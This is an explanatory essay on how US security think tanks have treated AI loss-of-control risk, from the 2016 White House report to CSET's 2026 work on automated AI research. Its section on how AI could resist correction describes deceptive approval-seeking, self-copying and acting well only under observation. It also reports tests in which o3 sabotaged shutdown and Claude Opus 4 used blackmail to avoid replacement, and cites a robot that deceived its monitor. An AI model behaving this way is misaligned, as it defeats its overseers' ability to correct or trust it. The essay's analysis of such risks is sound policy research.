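# How National-Security Think Tanks Treat Catastrophic and Loss-of-Control Risk from AI

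## Security think tanks and the risks in question

A national-security think tank is a research organisation, usually a nonprofit outside government, that studies defence and foreign policy and tries to inform the officials who make it. Such think tanks have written about artificial intelligence (AI) for years, mostly in connection with weapons, computer chips and the rivalry between the United States and China. A smaller group of researchers had long argued that very capable AI systems might escape human control and kill a great many people, or everyone, but think tanks barely addressed this claim until about 2023. Five American institutions have since taken up parts of it, to very different degrees: the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the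 Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

### What a think tank does

Think tanks publish reports, which usually end in recommendations to Congress or a government department, but much of their other work happens out of public view. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a Quincy Institute study of who funds American think tanks, describes scholars who advise on pending bills, write questions for members of Congress to ask at hearings, testify at those hearings and sometimes help draft the law. By the study's count, the House of Representatives called on CSIS for testimony more than on any other think tank over two recent sessions of Congress.

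Think tanks also run tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis while a facilitator feeds them news and asks for decisions. The method has a long history at RAND, whose researchers turned wargaming into an analytic tool during the Cold War. RAND now applies it to AI, and says its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and foreign partners.

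Staff also move between these institutes and government. CSET counts preparing its staff for government posts as part of its work, and within a few years of its founding it had former employees at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021), a critical article, counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the new Biden administration. Jason Matheny moved in the other direction, directing the US intelligence community's research agency before he led CSET in its first years. A concept that becomes accepted at one of these institutes may therefore enter government with a new appointee, even if no one there has read the report it came from.

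However, a think tank's good relations with government can lapse. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, the Defense Department announced in 2026 that it would bar service members from certain graduate programmes and fellowships at CNAS and several other institutions.

### The five institutions

RAND is by far the oldest and largest of these think tanks. The US Army Air Forces set it up in 1946 as a project within the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948, according to RAND's *Our History*. Besides security, it studies health, education and housing, and it runs four federally funded research centres, independent bodies that do research for the US government. RAND took an early interest in AI, and six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on the subject, published in 1963, began as RAND reports.

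CSIS, founded in 1962, is a bipartisan institute in Washington that covers most of foreign and security policy. Its AI work is spread over several programmes. The page that introduces this work, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents AI as a race for dominance that will decide who shapes the global order. The titles listed there for winter 2025–26 deal with Russian command systems, Nvidia's chip sales to China, food security and the Pentagon's trouble evaluating AI.

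CNAS is also bipartisan and based in Washington, but it is smaller and concentrates on national security. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, which describes CNAS's main AI project, lists "future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems" among the risks the project will study, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and US–China competition.

CSET, part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, opened in 2019 and specialises in data, for example on Chinese military purchasing. Its executive director, Helen Toner, previously worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to her CSET staff profile (*Helen Toner*). In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research. In its annual report, CSET (2026) described this topic as central among AI insiders and largely absent from policy discussion.

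The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is based in the San Francisco Bay Area rather than Washington. Its co-founder and chief executive, Philip Reiner, worked in the Obama White House, at the Pentagon and for the weapons maker Raytheon, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Philip Reiner*. IST's three fields are cybersecurity, the stability of relations between nuclear powers, and AI. Under AI, it lists both loss of control and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

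### Who pays

Security think tanks get their money from governments, companies, foundations and individuals, in proportions that vary widely. RAND depends mainly on federal work. Its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $555.7 million for fiscal year 2025. About three quarters of that came from contracts and grants, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the contract and grant revenue from American sources. Contributions, which include philanthropy, nearly tripled in a year to $96.7 million.

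The other institutes depend more on donors. By the Quincy Institute's count, large defence companies gave at least $6.6 million to CNAS and $4.1 million to CSIS between 2019 and 2023. Its update for 2024, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), reports another $1.42 million from such firms to CNAS. Foreign governments also give. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* lists four government donors in its top band, $250,000 and up, which are the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

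The Quincy Institute, which compiled these figures, is a think tank that campaigns against what it regards as an overly militarised foreign policy. Its totals are probably too low, because donations are often listed only in ranges and the totals use the bottom of each range. More importantly for AI, the tracker covers governments and Pentagon contractors but leaves out foundations, which have paid for much of the work on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy provided the money that launched CSET, and it filed a further $8 million grant in January 2021 under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It was the main source of the more than $100 million committed to CSET for 2019 to 2025. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, also supports the CNAS project that lists loss of control. Google's charitable arm was one of CSET's two largest donors in 2025, and Nvidia made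 a small gift.

Records of payments cannot show whether money determines a think tank's findings. RAND maintains that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings, but acknowledges in its answers to common questions that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics. By that account, money affects what an institute studies even if every conclusion is independent. This effect is considerable for a subject that few government clients had asked about before 2023.

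### How an AI system could come to resist correction

The researchers who worry most about losing control of AI work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Their argument begins with the fact that developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In training, developers run a model on an enormous number of examples and tasks, score what it does, and adjust the numbers inside it, called model weights, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

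This kind of scoring measures behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several different goals. Suppose human graders reward a model whenever they approve of its work. A model that aims to do good work and one that aims to win approval will earn similar marks until the second finds a way to win approval for bad work. Until then, the developers cannot tell from the marks alone which of the two they have. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases where an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

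Instrumental convergence is the claim that resources and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of goals, including mundane ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it can usually achieve more of it with money, computing power and access to other machines, and it can achieve nothing after someone switches it off. The claim does not require the system to have malice, consciousness or an instinct for survival.

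A wrong goal becomes more dangerous as an AI system becomes more capable. If the system is weak, people notice the problem and retrain it. A system that can plan, write software, persuade people and reason about its own situation might foresee the correction and act to prevent it. It could copy itself elsewhere or, more simply, behave well while people are checking, in which case good test results would no longer be reassuring. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or better across most intellectual tasks (definitions vary), and for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain.

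Each step can be challenged. Many goals fit the training record, but that does not make a harmful one likely, and training may in practice produce goals close enough to the intended ones. The claim about resources assumes a system that pursues aims persistently, which is a poor description of a chatbot answering one question. It is a much better description of an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, and developers have moved steadily towards agents. To resist correction, a system needs access to the right machines as well as capability, and people can restrict that access.

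Two tests from the spring of 2025 bear on that last step. Testers found that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown procedure and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. CSET's Toner commented on the findings in HuffPost that June. Both tests used staged situations, so they show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

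### Outcomes and causes

Discussions of AI risk often conflate several outcomes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse, up to and including extinction, the death of every human. A plague that killed nine in ten people would end civilisation as we know it, but it would fall far short of extinction because some 800 million people would survive.

Loss of control, unlike catastrophe, describes a situation rather than an amount of harm. It means that people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system, although researchers dispute the exact definition. It might last an hour and hurt no one, or it might be permanent. A catastrophe can also happen while an AI system is doing exactly what its user asks.

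That last case is misuse, one of three causes that writers commonly distinguish. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system fails, as when software mistakes an airliner for a missile. In misalignment, the system may work very competently, but towards something its developers did not want. "Rogue AI" is a looser term for a system that acts against or outside its operators' authority. Writers do not always separate these categories. CSET, for instance, has used "AI safety" for the study of unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems, which covers both accidents and misalignment.

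The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so securing the weights makes theft harder and slows proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. But it gives little protection against a misaligned model run by its own developer. An institute can therefore do much serious work on catastrophic risk from AI and hardly address alignment researchers' main concern.

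### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Security institutes brought their own concepts to AI, most of them from the Cold War. One is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. In the classic case, from RAND's early work, researchers helped the US Air Force ensure that its bombers would survive a surprise Soviet attack, so that Moscow could expect equally devastating retaliation.

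Strategic stability exists when no rival state has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate. RAND researchers pioneered the related idea of "crisis stability", which meant avoiding steps that might alarm the other side into considering nuclear weapons. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and governments can escalate by accident or on purpose.

All of these terms concern rivals who can weigh costs against benefits. They apply fairly easily to two states racing to build AGI, but less obviously to an AI system that acts against its own operators, because such a system has no cities to threaten and its aims may be unknown.

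### The statement of May 2023

Alignment researchers had been making their argument for years before it reached policymakers in a form that was hard to ignore. That happened on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

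The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Officials could no longer attribute the idea that AI could cause human extinction only to outsiders, although a sceptic might answer that company heads have their own reasons for describing their products as immensely powerful.

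The sentence compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that security analysts already knew how to study. But it did not explain how extinction would happen, and it mentioned neither misalignment nor loss of control. A reader from the security world could agree with all of it while picturing terrorists with a pathogen, or two nuclear powers in a crisis that AI had made worse. It was still unclear how far the five institutions would engage with AI that people cannot correct, whether they would use the alignment researchers' terms or their own, and what those terms would leave out.

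## 2014–2022: Superintelligence set aside, accidents and escalation studied

The claim that a very capable AI system might escape human control reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly, possibly within hours, far surpass human ability, and would then either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings, and in January 2015 both signed a widely publicized open letter on AI. Over the next few years, American officials and security analysts explained, usually briefly, why they did not plan to act on the idea. They spent most of their effort on weapons that might malfunction and crises that might escalate.

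### The White House and the Pentagon's advisers

In October 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council distinguished "narrow" AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation or driving, from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It judged that AGI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

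Besides pointing to the distance in time, the council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the milder problems already visible in security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on the longer term. It also asked a federal subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report them to senior officials. Researchers had suggested milestones such as a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, or a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then apply what it had learned to writing poetry in Russian. By 2023, ordinary chatbots were moving between tasks like translation and poetry.

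The council's estimate of "at least decades" was firmer than some of the evidence in the same document justified. It cited a survey in which half of the responding AI researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds of arriving by 2040, then 24 years away. The council fairly called such predictions highly uncertain, but its own was no less uncertain.

The "same policies" argument is about half right. Research on testing and securing AI systems is worth funding whether or not superintelligence is possible. But a government that took the danger seriously would also want to fund some things it otherwise had little reason to, such as a plan for shutting down a system that resists shutdown. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, an essay whose author had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected instead that artificial brains could vary in size as much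 as buildings and ships do. The people who could afford the largest would then get far ahead of everyone else, and ordinary humans would no longer take part in the most important policy discussions.

Three months later, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was blunter. JASON is a historically secretive group of scientists that advises the US government, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office had commissioned the study. JASON wrote that the supposed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It concluded that AGI was at most a small part of what made AI relevant to the Pentagon and advised the department to keep its AGI research modest. It supported its view by quoting a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat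 to humankind. But the panel had looked ahead only to 2030, and saying that a threat is not imminent is a much weaker claim than saying that the idea of it is uninformed.

JASON mainly argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had transformed AI without bringing general intelligence any closer. It pointed to board games. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, commentators said Go would require something like human intuition. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat a Go champion by combining neural networks with fast search and learning by trial and error, but JASON did not regard this as a breakthrough in general cognition.

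This is a reasonable reading of AlphaGo, but if every success is taken to show that the task never needed general intelligence, then no series of successes can show that general intelligence is getting closer. JASON itself observed that the boundary between AI and AGI kept moving. It also guessed that deep learning might affect AGI only modestly, which now looks wrong because the general-purpose models of the 2020s are deep neural networks.

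JASON also objected to the word "autonomy". It argued that an unmanned aircraft that lands on a carrier follows a complicated set of rules and is not even a small step towards a machine that sets its own goals. That described the weapons of 2017 well, but it did not answer alignment researchers, who worry about goals that a machine acquires in training rather than goals it chooses.

The Pentagon had also asked JASON, referring to the 2015 open letter, whether anyone could verify that AI systems would do what their owners wanted. JASON answered that verification was "at present, immature". It explained that deep neural networks approximate functions with millions of dimensions, whose shape is so intricate that people have very little intuition for how the networks will fail. The study called existential fears uninformed, but it also acknowledged that nobody had a dependable way to check what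 these systems would do. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, omitted that caveat.

### Remote, untestable or less urgent

Think-tank writers who mentioned superintelligence usually dismissed it in a sentence. In Foreign Affairs (2019), Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, wrote that current AI was far removed from computers that become self-aware and turn on their creators. Others set the subject aside when defining their scope. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) dealt mainly with narrow applications, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) specified "Narrow AI not General AI" in slides for a study of AI.

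These remarks were based on three different reasons, some better than others. The most common was that the technology was a long way off. That forecast was defensible in 2016, but it needs regular checking, so the White House request to monitor milestones mattered more than the dismissive sentence that people remembered.

Few texts said outright that claims about superintelligence were untestable, but several came close. The White House report cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, found it hard to justify rigorously any one school of thought about AI progress over the others. Researchers also had no machine with lasting goals of its own to examine. These limits are a reason to hold any view of superintelligence tentatively, including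 the view that it will not happen, but they do not make its probability low.

The last reason was that nearer-term military problems were pressing. Armed forces were already buying AI, and a think tank with limited staff and Pentagon clients could expect to do more good by studying systems about to enter service. This is a sound way to set priorities, but it isn't evidence about superintelligence.

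### Autonomous weapons that nobody can recall in time

The most immediate of those problems was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats discussed them at the United Nations in May 2014, and many supporters of a ban proposed keeping every weapon under "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre (2015) examined that phrase in a CNAS working paper, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation.

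Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons before joining CNAS, then turned from the law and ethics of these weapons to how they might go wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that they could prove uncontrollable in real environments. According to Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, the causes he had in mind were design failures and hacking, spoofing and manipulation by an enemy. A soldier who misreads a situation usually makes one mistake at a time, but a thousand weapons with the same software may all make the same mistake before anyone notices. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* reported that Scharre's answer was to always keep a human "in the loop", so that a person must approve the decision to attack.

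The speed of combat makes that answer difficult. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre described Chinese military writers who expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions. An army that insists on human approval may lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to hand more of the fighting to machines, even if both would prefer to keep control. Scharre thought that giving up effective control in war could be catastrophic.

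He later applied similar reasoning to the development of AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that an AI arms race was under way but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. People worried about superintelligence say much the same about the companies trying to build it, but Scharre was writing about governments deploying unsafe weapons.

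### Danzig and the loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, used the phrase "loss of control" in the subtitle of a 2018 CNAS report, five years before the 2023 statement on extinction. *Technology Roulette* covers the risks that armed forces run when many of them pursue technological superiority at once, with AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems among its subjects. Danzig expected new technologies that were complex, opaque and closely connected to produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which are undesigned behaviours that arise when systems interact. He predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

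Danzig argued that military superiority would not help, because it is meant to deter attacks and accidents cannot be deterred. Rivals also tend to copy new technology quickly, and Danzig expected many of them to spend less on safety than the United States does. As more of these systems come into use and interact, there are more ways for something to go wrong. Successfully pursuing superiority would therefore increase the danger. Danzig added that nobody could estimate the risk reliably and that he saw no way to eliminate it.

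He also disagreed with Scharre's remedy, writing that keeping humans in the loop was of little and declining benefit. He told Breaking Defense, in *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), that a decision would probably reach human operators too late for them to change the outcome, so engineers had to build in safeguards from the start. His model was nuclear weapons, which governments restrict with physical controls and arms agreements, although he considered them easier to contain than AI. The disagreement was evidently friendly, since Scharre hosted CNAS's launch event for the report, which had speakers from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

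Danzig also recommended that the armed forces plan for accidents with some of the energy they put into planning for attacks. He wanted designers to consider how a system fails and recovers as well as how well it performs. Citing the insecurity of computer networks, he argued that adding control once people depend on a technology is enormously expensive and perhaps impossible. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans, because a pathogen or an AI system that escaped in one country could harm every other.

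### RAND's workshops on AI and nuclear war

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops where AI researchers and nuclear specialists discussed whether AI could make nuclear war more likely by 2040. RAND paid for the workshops from donations and its own income rather than a government contract. Edward Geist, who trained as a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote up the results.

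The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them from RAND. It began with politics, on the theory that the future world order is easier to predict than AI. The organisers offered four scenarios: Russia gains a clear lead in strategic nuclear arms, China reaches parity with the two largest arsenals, Pakistan stops an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbours. The participants then described the forces each side would have and looked for uses of AI that might appeal to each side.

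The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including leading AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. They discussed whether AI could find an enemy's hidden missiles and whether it should advise leaders in a crisis. The third, near Washington, had 15, including officials from the Army, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They discussed what they would do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

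Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. The "Complacents", mostly people with a technical outlook, thought nuclear war too complex and the data too poor for AI to change much. The "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it barely worked, and some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. The "Subversionists" focused on how easily an enemy can fool or corrupt an AI system, and could conclude that AI either lowers or raises the risk of nuclear war. A country that knows how to hide its missiles from an enemy's AI feels safer, but one that believes it can blind the enemy's warning system may be tempted to strike first.

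Mobile missile launchers illustrate the Alarmists' concern. Russia and China move many of their missiles by road or rail so that an attacker cannot destroy them all at once and must expect retaliation. That protection would weaken if AI could combine satellite pictures and other data well enough to follow the launchers. RAND's model suggested that tracking the launchers would not be enough to destroy them, because a launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, covering a single launcher would take three of the large warheads carried by American submarines, or five of the smaller type. Cruise missiles fired from close by would need only one or two warheads, but an attacker would first have to move the missiles there, and the other side might see them.

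But a government cannot be sure how well its rival's tracking works. If it fears losing its missiles, it may build more or launch early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn therefore thought AI might be dangerous because it worked just well enough to create doubt.

Their other case was an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play parts of military wargames better than people, and that commanders would then treat its advice as equal to a human adviser's. But nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so there are no real data to train such a system on, and an enemy could corrupt whatever data it was trained on or feed it misleading signals. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI acquired a new capability, before people understood its limits.

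Three meetings with fifty places in total cannot represent expert opinion, and Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers who came cared more about safety than most of their colleagues. That makes their treatment of superintelligence more revealing. They summarised Bostrom's argument, listed superintelligence as one of four possible futures, and recorded each camp's view of it. The Complacents considered it unlikely but probably safer than human control. The Alarmists considered it eventually inevitable and likely to destroy humanity, whether deliberately or by accident. The Subversionists expected that neither its owners nor their enemies would be able to control it.

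Geist and Lohn then set superintelligence aside because it made their question pointless. A benevolent superintelligence would prevent nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many other ways to kill everyone. This is a sound reason to leave it out of a paper on nuclear strategy, though somebody else would then have to study it. Their summary correctly reported that a superintelligence might destroy humanity incidentally, without malice. In their conclusion, however, the idea that the experts had dismissed was the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent machines attacking with nuclear weapons, a scenario Bostrom's argument did not require.

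### Agreements between rivals

This work on accidents and escalation raised the question of what rival states could do together. Most officials and analysts at RAND's third workshop doubted that arms control could apply to AI itself, and many thought that doing so would require unacceptable measures such as interning AI researchers. Some AI researchers in San Francisco had been more hopeful, pointing out that only a few factories made the necessary chips, which might give governments something to control. Geist and Lohn preferred narrower agreements, such as a promise not to station certain weapons within range of an opponent's mobile launchers. They also discussed the more radical idea of giving an opponent a copy of one's own AI adviser, so that the opponent would know what might provoke a strike.

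Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary and let rivals reduce the chance of misunderstanding without giving up weapons. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Scharre considered how states might reduce the risks of military AI, and in 2021 he and Michael Horowitz wrote a CNAS report on confidence-building measures for it. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophes at Cambridge, later observed that most states developing military AI had neither agreed on firm limits on its use nor begun confidence-building with their perceived adversaries.

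A state can also reduce some of the risk alone. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, an essay hosted by IST, retired RAND researcher Davis (2019) urged the United States to put more weight on assured control and avoiding accidents as it modernised its nuclear command system.

### Whether "dismissal" is a fair word

"Dismissal" is accurate for some of these texts. JASON called the existential claim uninformed without engaging with the argument behind it, and Scharre's line about a robot uprising addressed a film plot. The word is less fair to the White House report, which recommended that the government keep watching, or to Geist and Lohn, who explained what they left out and why.

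Maas and colleagues found that researchers on global catastrophic risk had in turn, with few exceptions, paid little attention to military AI. They examined it themselves, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions. They concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one soon, but that AI in and around nuclear weapons had much greater potential to do so. This supports RAND's choice of subject.

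The security analysts had also described, in their own terms, much of what worries alignment researchers. JASON described verification as immature, meaning that it was hard to know what a trained system would do. Scharre explained how competition pushes people to give up control they would rather keep. Danzig explained why a human supervisor may not be a safeguard and why it is so hard to regain control of a technology once a society depends on it.

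These researchers did not study a system that acts to prevent its own correction. The failures in Scharre's and Danzig's work come from faults, unforeseen interactions or enemy interference. Testing, backup systems and recovery plans are sensible remedies for such failures, but they are much less reliable against a system that behaves well only while people are checking. The Subversionists at RAND's workshops came closest, because they assumed an intelligent opponent looking for ways around every safeguard, but they assumed this opponent would be in a rival government rather than the AI system itself.

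## 2019–2026: Why CSET and CSIS wrote mostly about competition

Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about Danzig's report, which warned that the pursuit of technological superiority could itself cause disasters. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch CSET. Its explanation of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, endorsed Danzig's warning and applied it to AI accidents and arms races. Over the next seven years, however, CSET published far more about competition with China than about losing control of AI, as did CSIS, which was not founded to address such risks.

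### What the two centres published

Much of CSET's work is quantitative. In October 2021, it published a study of nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence firms had awarded in 2020. A later study covered nearly 3,000 contract awards and, according to CSET's *Our Research*, informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Other teams trace the supply chain for advanced chips, study the AI workforce and translate Chinese government documents. *Our Research* also mentions AGI, but as something that China is aggressively pursuing.

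CSIS works less with data and more with commentary, podcasts and events. It covers export controls, the Pentagon's use of AI and the American technology industry's position abroad. Its project *AI and the Future of Conflict* includes research on how AI could help mediators organise documents and track proposals during negotiations.

A rough count supports the claim that CSET and CSIS wrote mostly about competition. The table classifies 32 items based on their titles and summaries: ten from CSET's *Reports* page around January 2021, ten from the same page for March and April 2025, and twelve that CSIS listed on its AI page between 19 December 2025 and 10 February 2026.

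| Main subject | CSET, early 2021 | CSET, spring 2025 | CSIS, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated Chinese policy documents | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Rivalry with China, chips, trade, research security | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Military use and cyber conflict | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Workforce, universities and other subjects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI that resists or escapes human control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-two items are a small sample, and the translations inflate CSET's share because a translation takes less work than a report. But leaving out the translations does not change the bottom row. The closest item was a CSIS podcast episode that discussed New York's AI safety bill. CSIS also held a conversation, listed as an event, with two writers of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks.

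### Accidents, agents and automated research at CSET

CSET also began writing early about AI that fails or slips out of control. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) used a framework from DeepMind's safety team to sort failures into three kinds. One is a failure of robustness, in which unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In their hypothetical example, an American missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a missile launch and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for an attack. Another is a failure of assurance, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Here they imagined dispatchers who watch software send ambulances to a few overwhelmed hospitals and do nothing, because its odd decisions had always worked out before.

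Failures of specification come closest to misalignment, because the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In the invented example, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line receives nothing and cannot have an outage. Arnold and Toner also cited a real robot that had learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

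They even wrote that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. They illustrated resistance by design with an autopilot whose stabilisation feature softens a pilot's sudden movements of the controls, but they gave no scenario for the learned kind, which is what alignment researchers fear.

Arnold and Toner recommended that the government collect reports of accidents and near misses, fund safety research, build a national platform for testing AI and work with other countries, possibly including China. They cited the federal database of aviation incidents as one example to follow. Collecting incident reports suits failures that investigators can study before the next one happens, but is much less useful if the first serious failure also prevents people from correcting the system. CSET also published a series of technical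 primers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which included introductions to inputs designed to fool a model and to research on why models act as they do.

In May 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI agents. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treated agency as a matter of degree. They described AI as more "agentic" the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself and the more directly it acts. Agents performed poorly at the time. When the organisers asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular Washington library, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small errors also add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

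In their workshop report, Toner and colleagues treated control as a design problem. They wanted agents designed so that people could interrupt them and undo their actions. They acknowledged that safety measures inside the model seemed to make bad behaviour less common but not to rule it out. They discussed how to interrupt an agent without causing damage, for instance by returning it to an earlier state, but not how to stop an agent that tries to avoid being interrupted.

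CSET came closest to the alignment researchers' concern in its July 2025 workshop on AI that does AI research. One participant from a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), warned that as AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it, and that if progress speeds up, they also have less time to react. "More speculatively", it added, several participants suggested that a misaligned system might use the automated research process for its own ends.

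The participants disagreed about how far automation would go, and the report set out four possibilities:

- In an "explosion", AI takes over more and more of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- In a "fizzle", automation also spreads, but each round of effort yields too little to keep progress accelerating, and capabilities level off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the whole. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and the remaining 10% took as long as before, research would go ten times faster and no more.
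- In an "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so researchers remain central.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart in advance. People who expect slow progress can say AI has automated only the easy tasks, while those who expect fast progress can say the remaining obstacles will soon be overcome. Toner, Beers and colleagues therefore warned that it might be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion beforehand or to rule one out.

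Even so, workshop participants broadly agreed that such an explosion was possible and that preparation should begin immediately. The 2016 White House report had argued that long-term fears should hardly affect current policy, but the CSET report listed options that make most sense if those fears might be justified. These included disclosure of how far companies have automated their research, protection for whistleblowers and "break-glass" plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. The report also noted that controls on computing power, a familiar CSET subject, could slow competitors' automation of AI research.

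Saif Khan, one of the workshop's organisers, went on to write about the subject at another think tank, the Institute for Progress. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded with 23 recommendations.

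### Agents and grand strategy at CSIS

Two CSIS papers from January 2026 touch on the same subjects less directly. *Lost in Definition*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, begins by objecting that companies use "agentic AI" for anything from a simple chatbot to a system that acts for long periods without supervision. A military buyer who asks for an agent may therefore get much more or much less autonomy than expected.

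The three writers distinguished three ways of thinking about an agent. The first locates agency inside the model and leads to technical tests and safeguards. The second looks at how a machine behaves in its physical surroundings and leads to field trials. The writers preferred the third, a "relational" view in which agency arises from how people, software and institutions work together. On this view, an assessment of an AI planning tool should consider its accuracy, whether junior officers feel able to question its advice, and who answers for a bad decision. The writers wanted vendors to state where a system fits into the work and what it may do without approval.

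This advice is useful even to someone worried about misalignment, because an agent with little authority has fewer ways to do harm. But stating what an agent may do does not prevent it from doing more. If a model hides its behaviour during tests or works around its permissions, the fault is largely in the model, and the technical view that Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen assigned to "specific tasks" becomes central.

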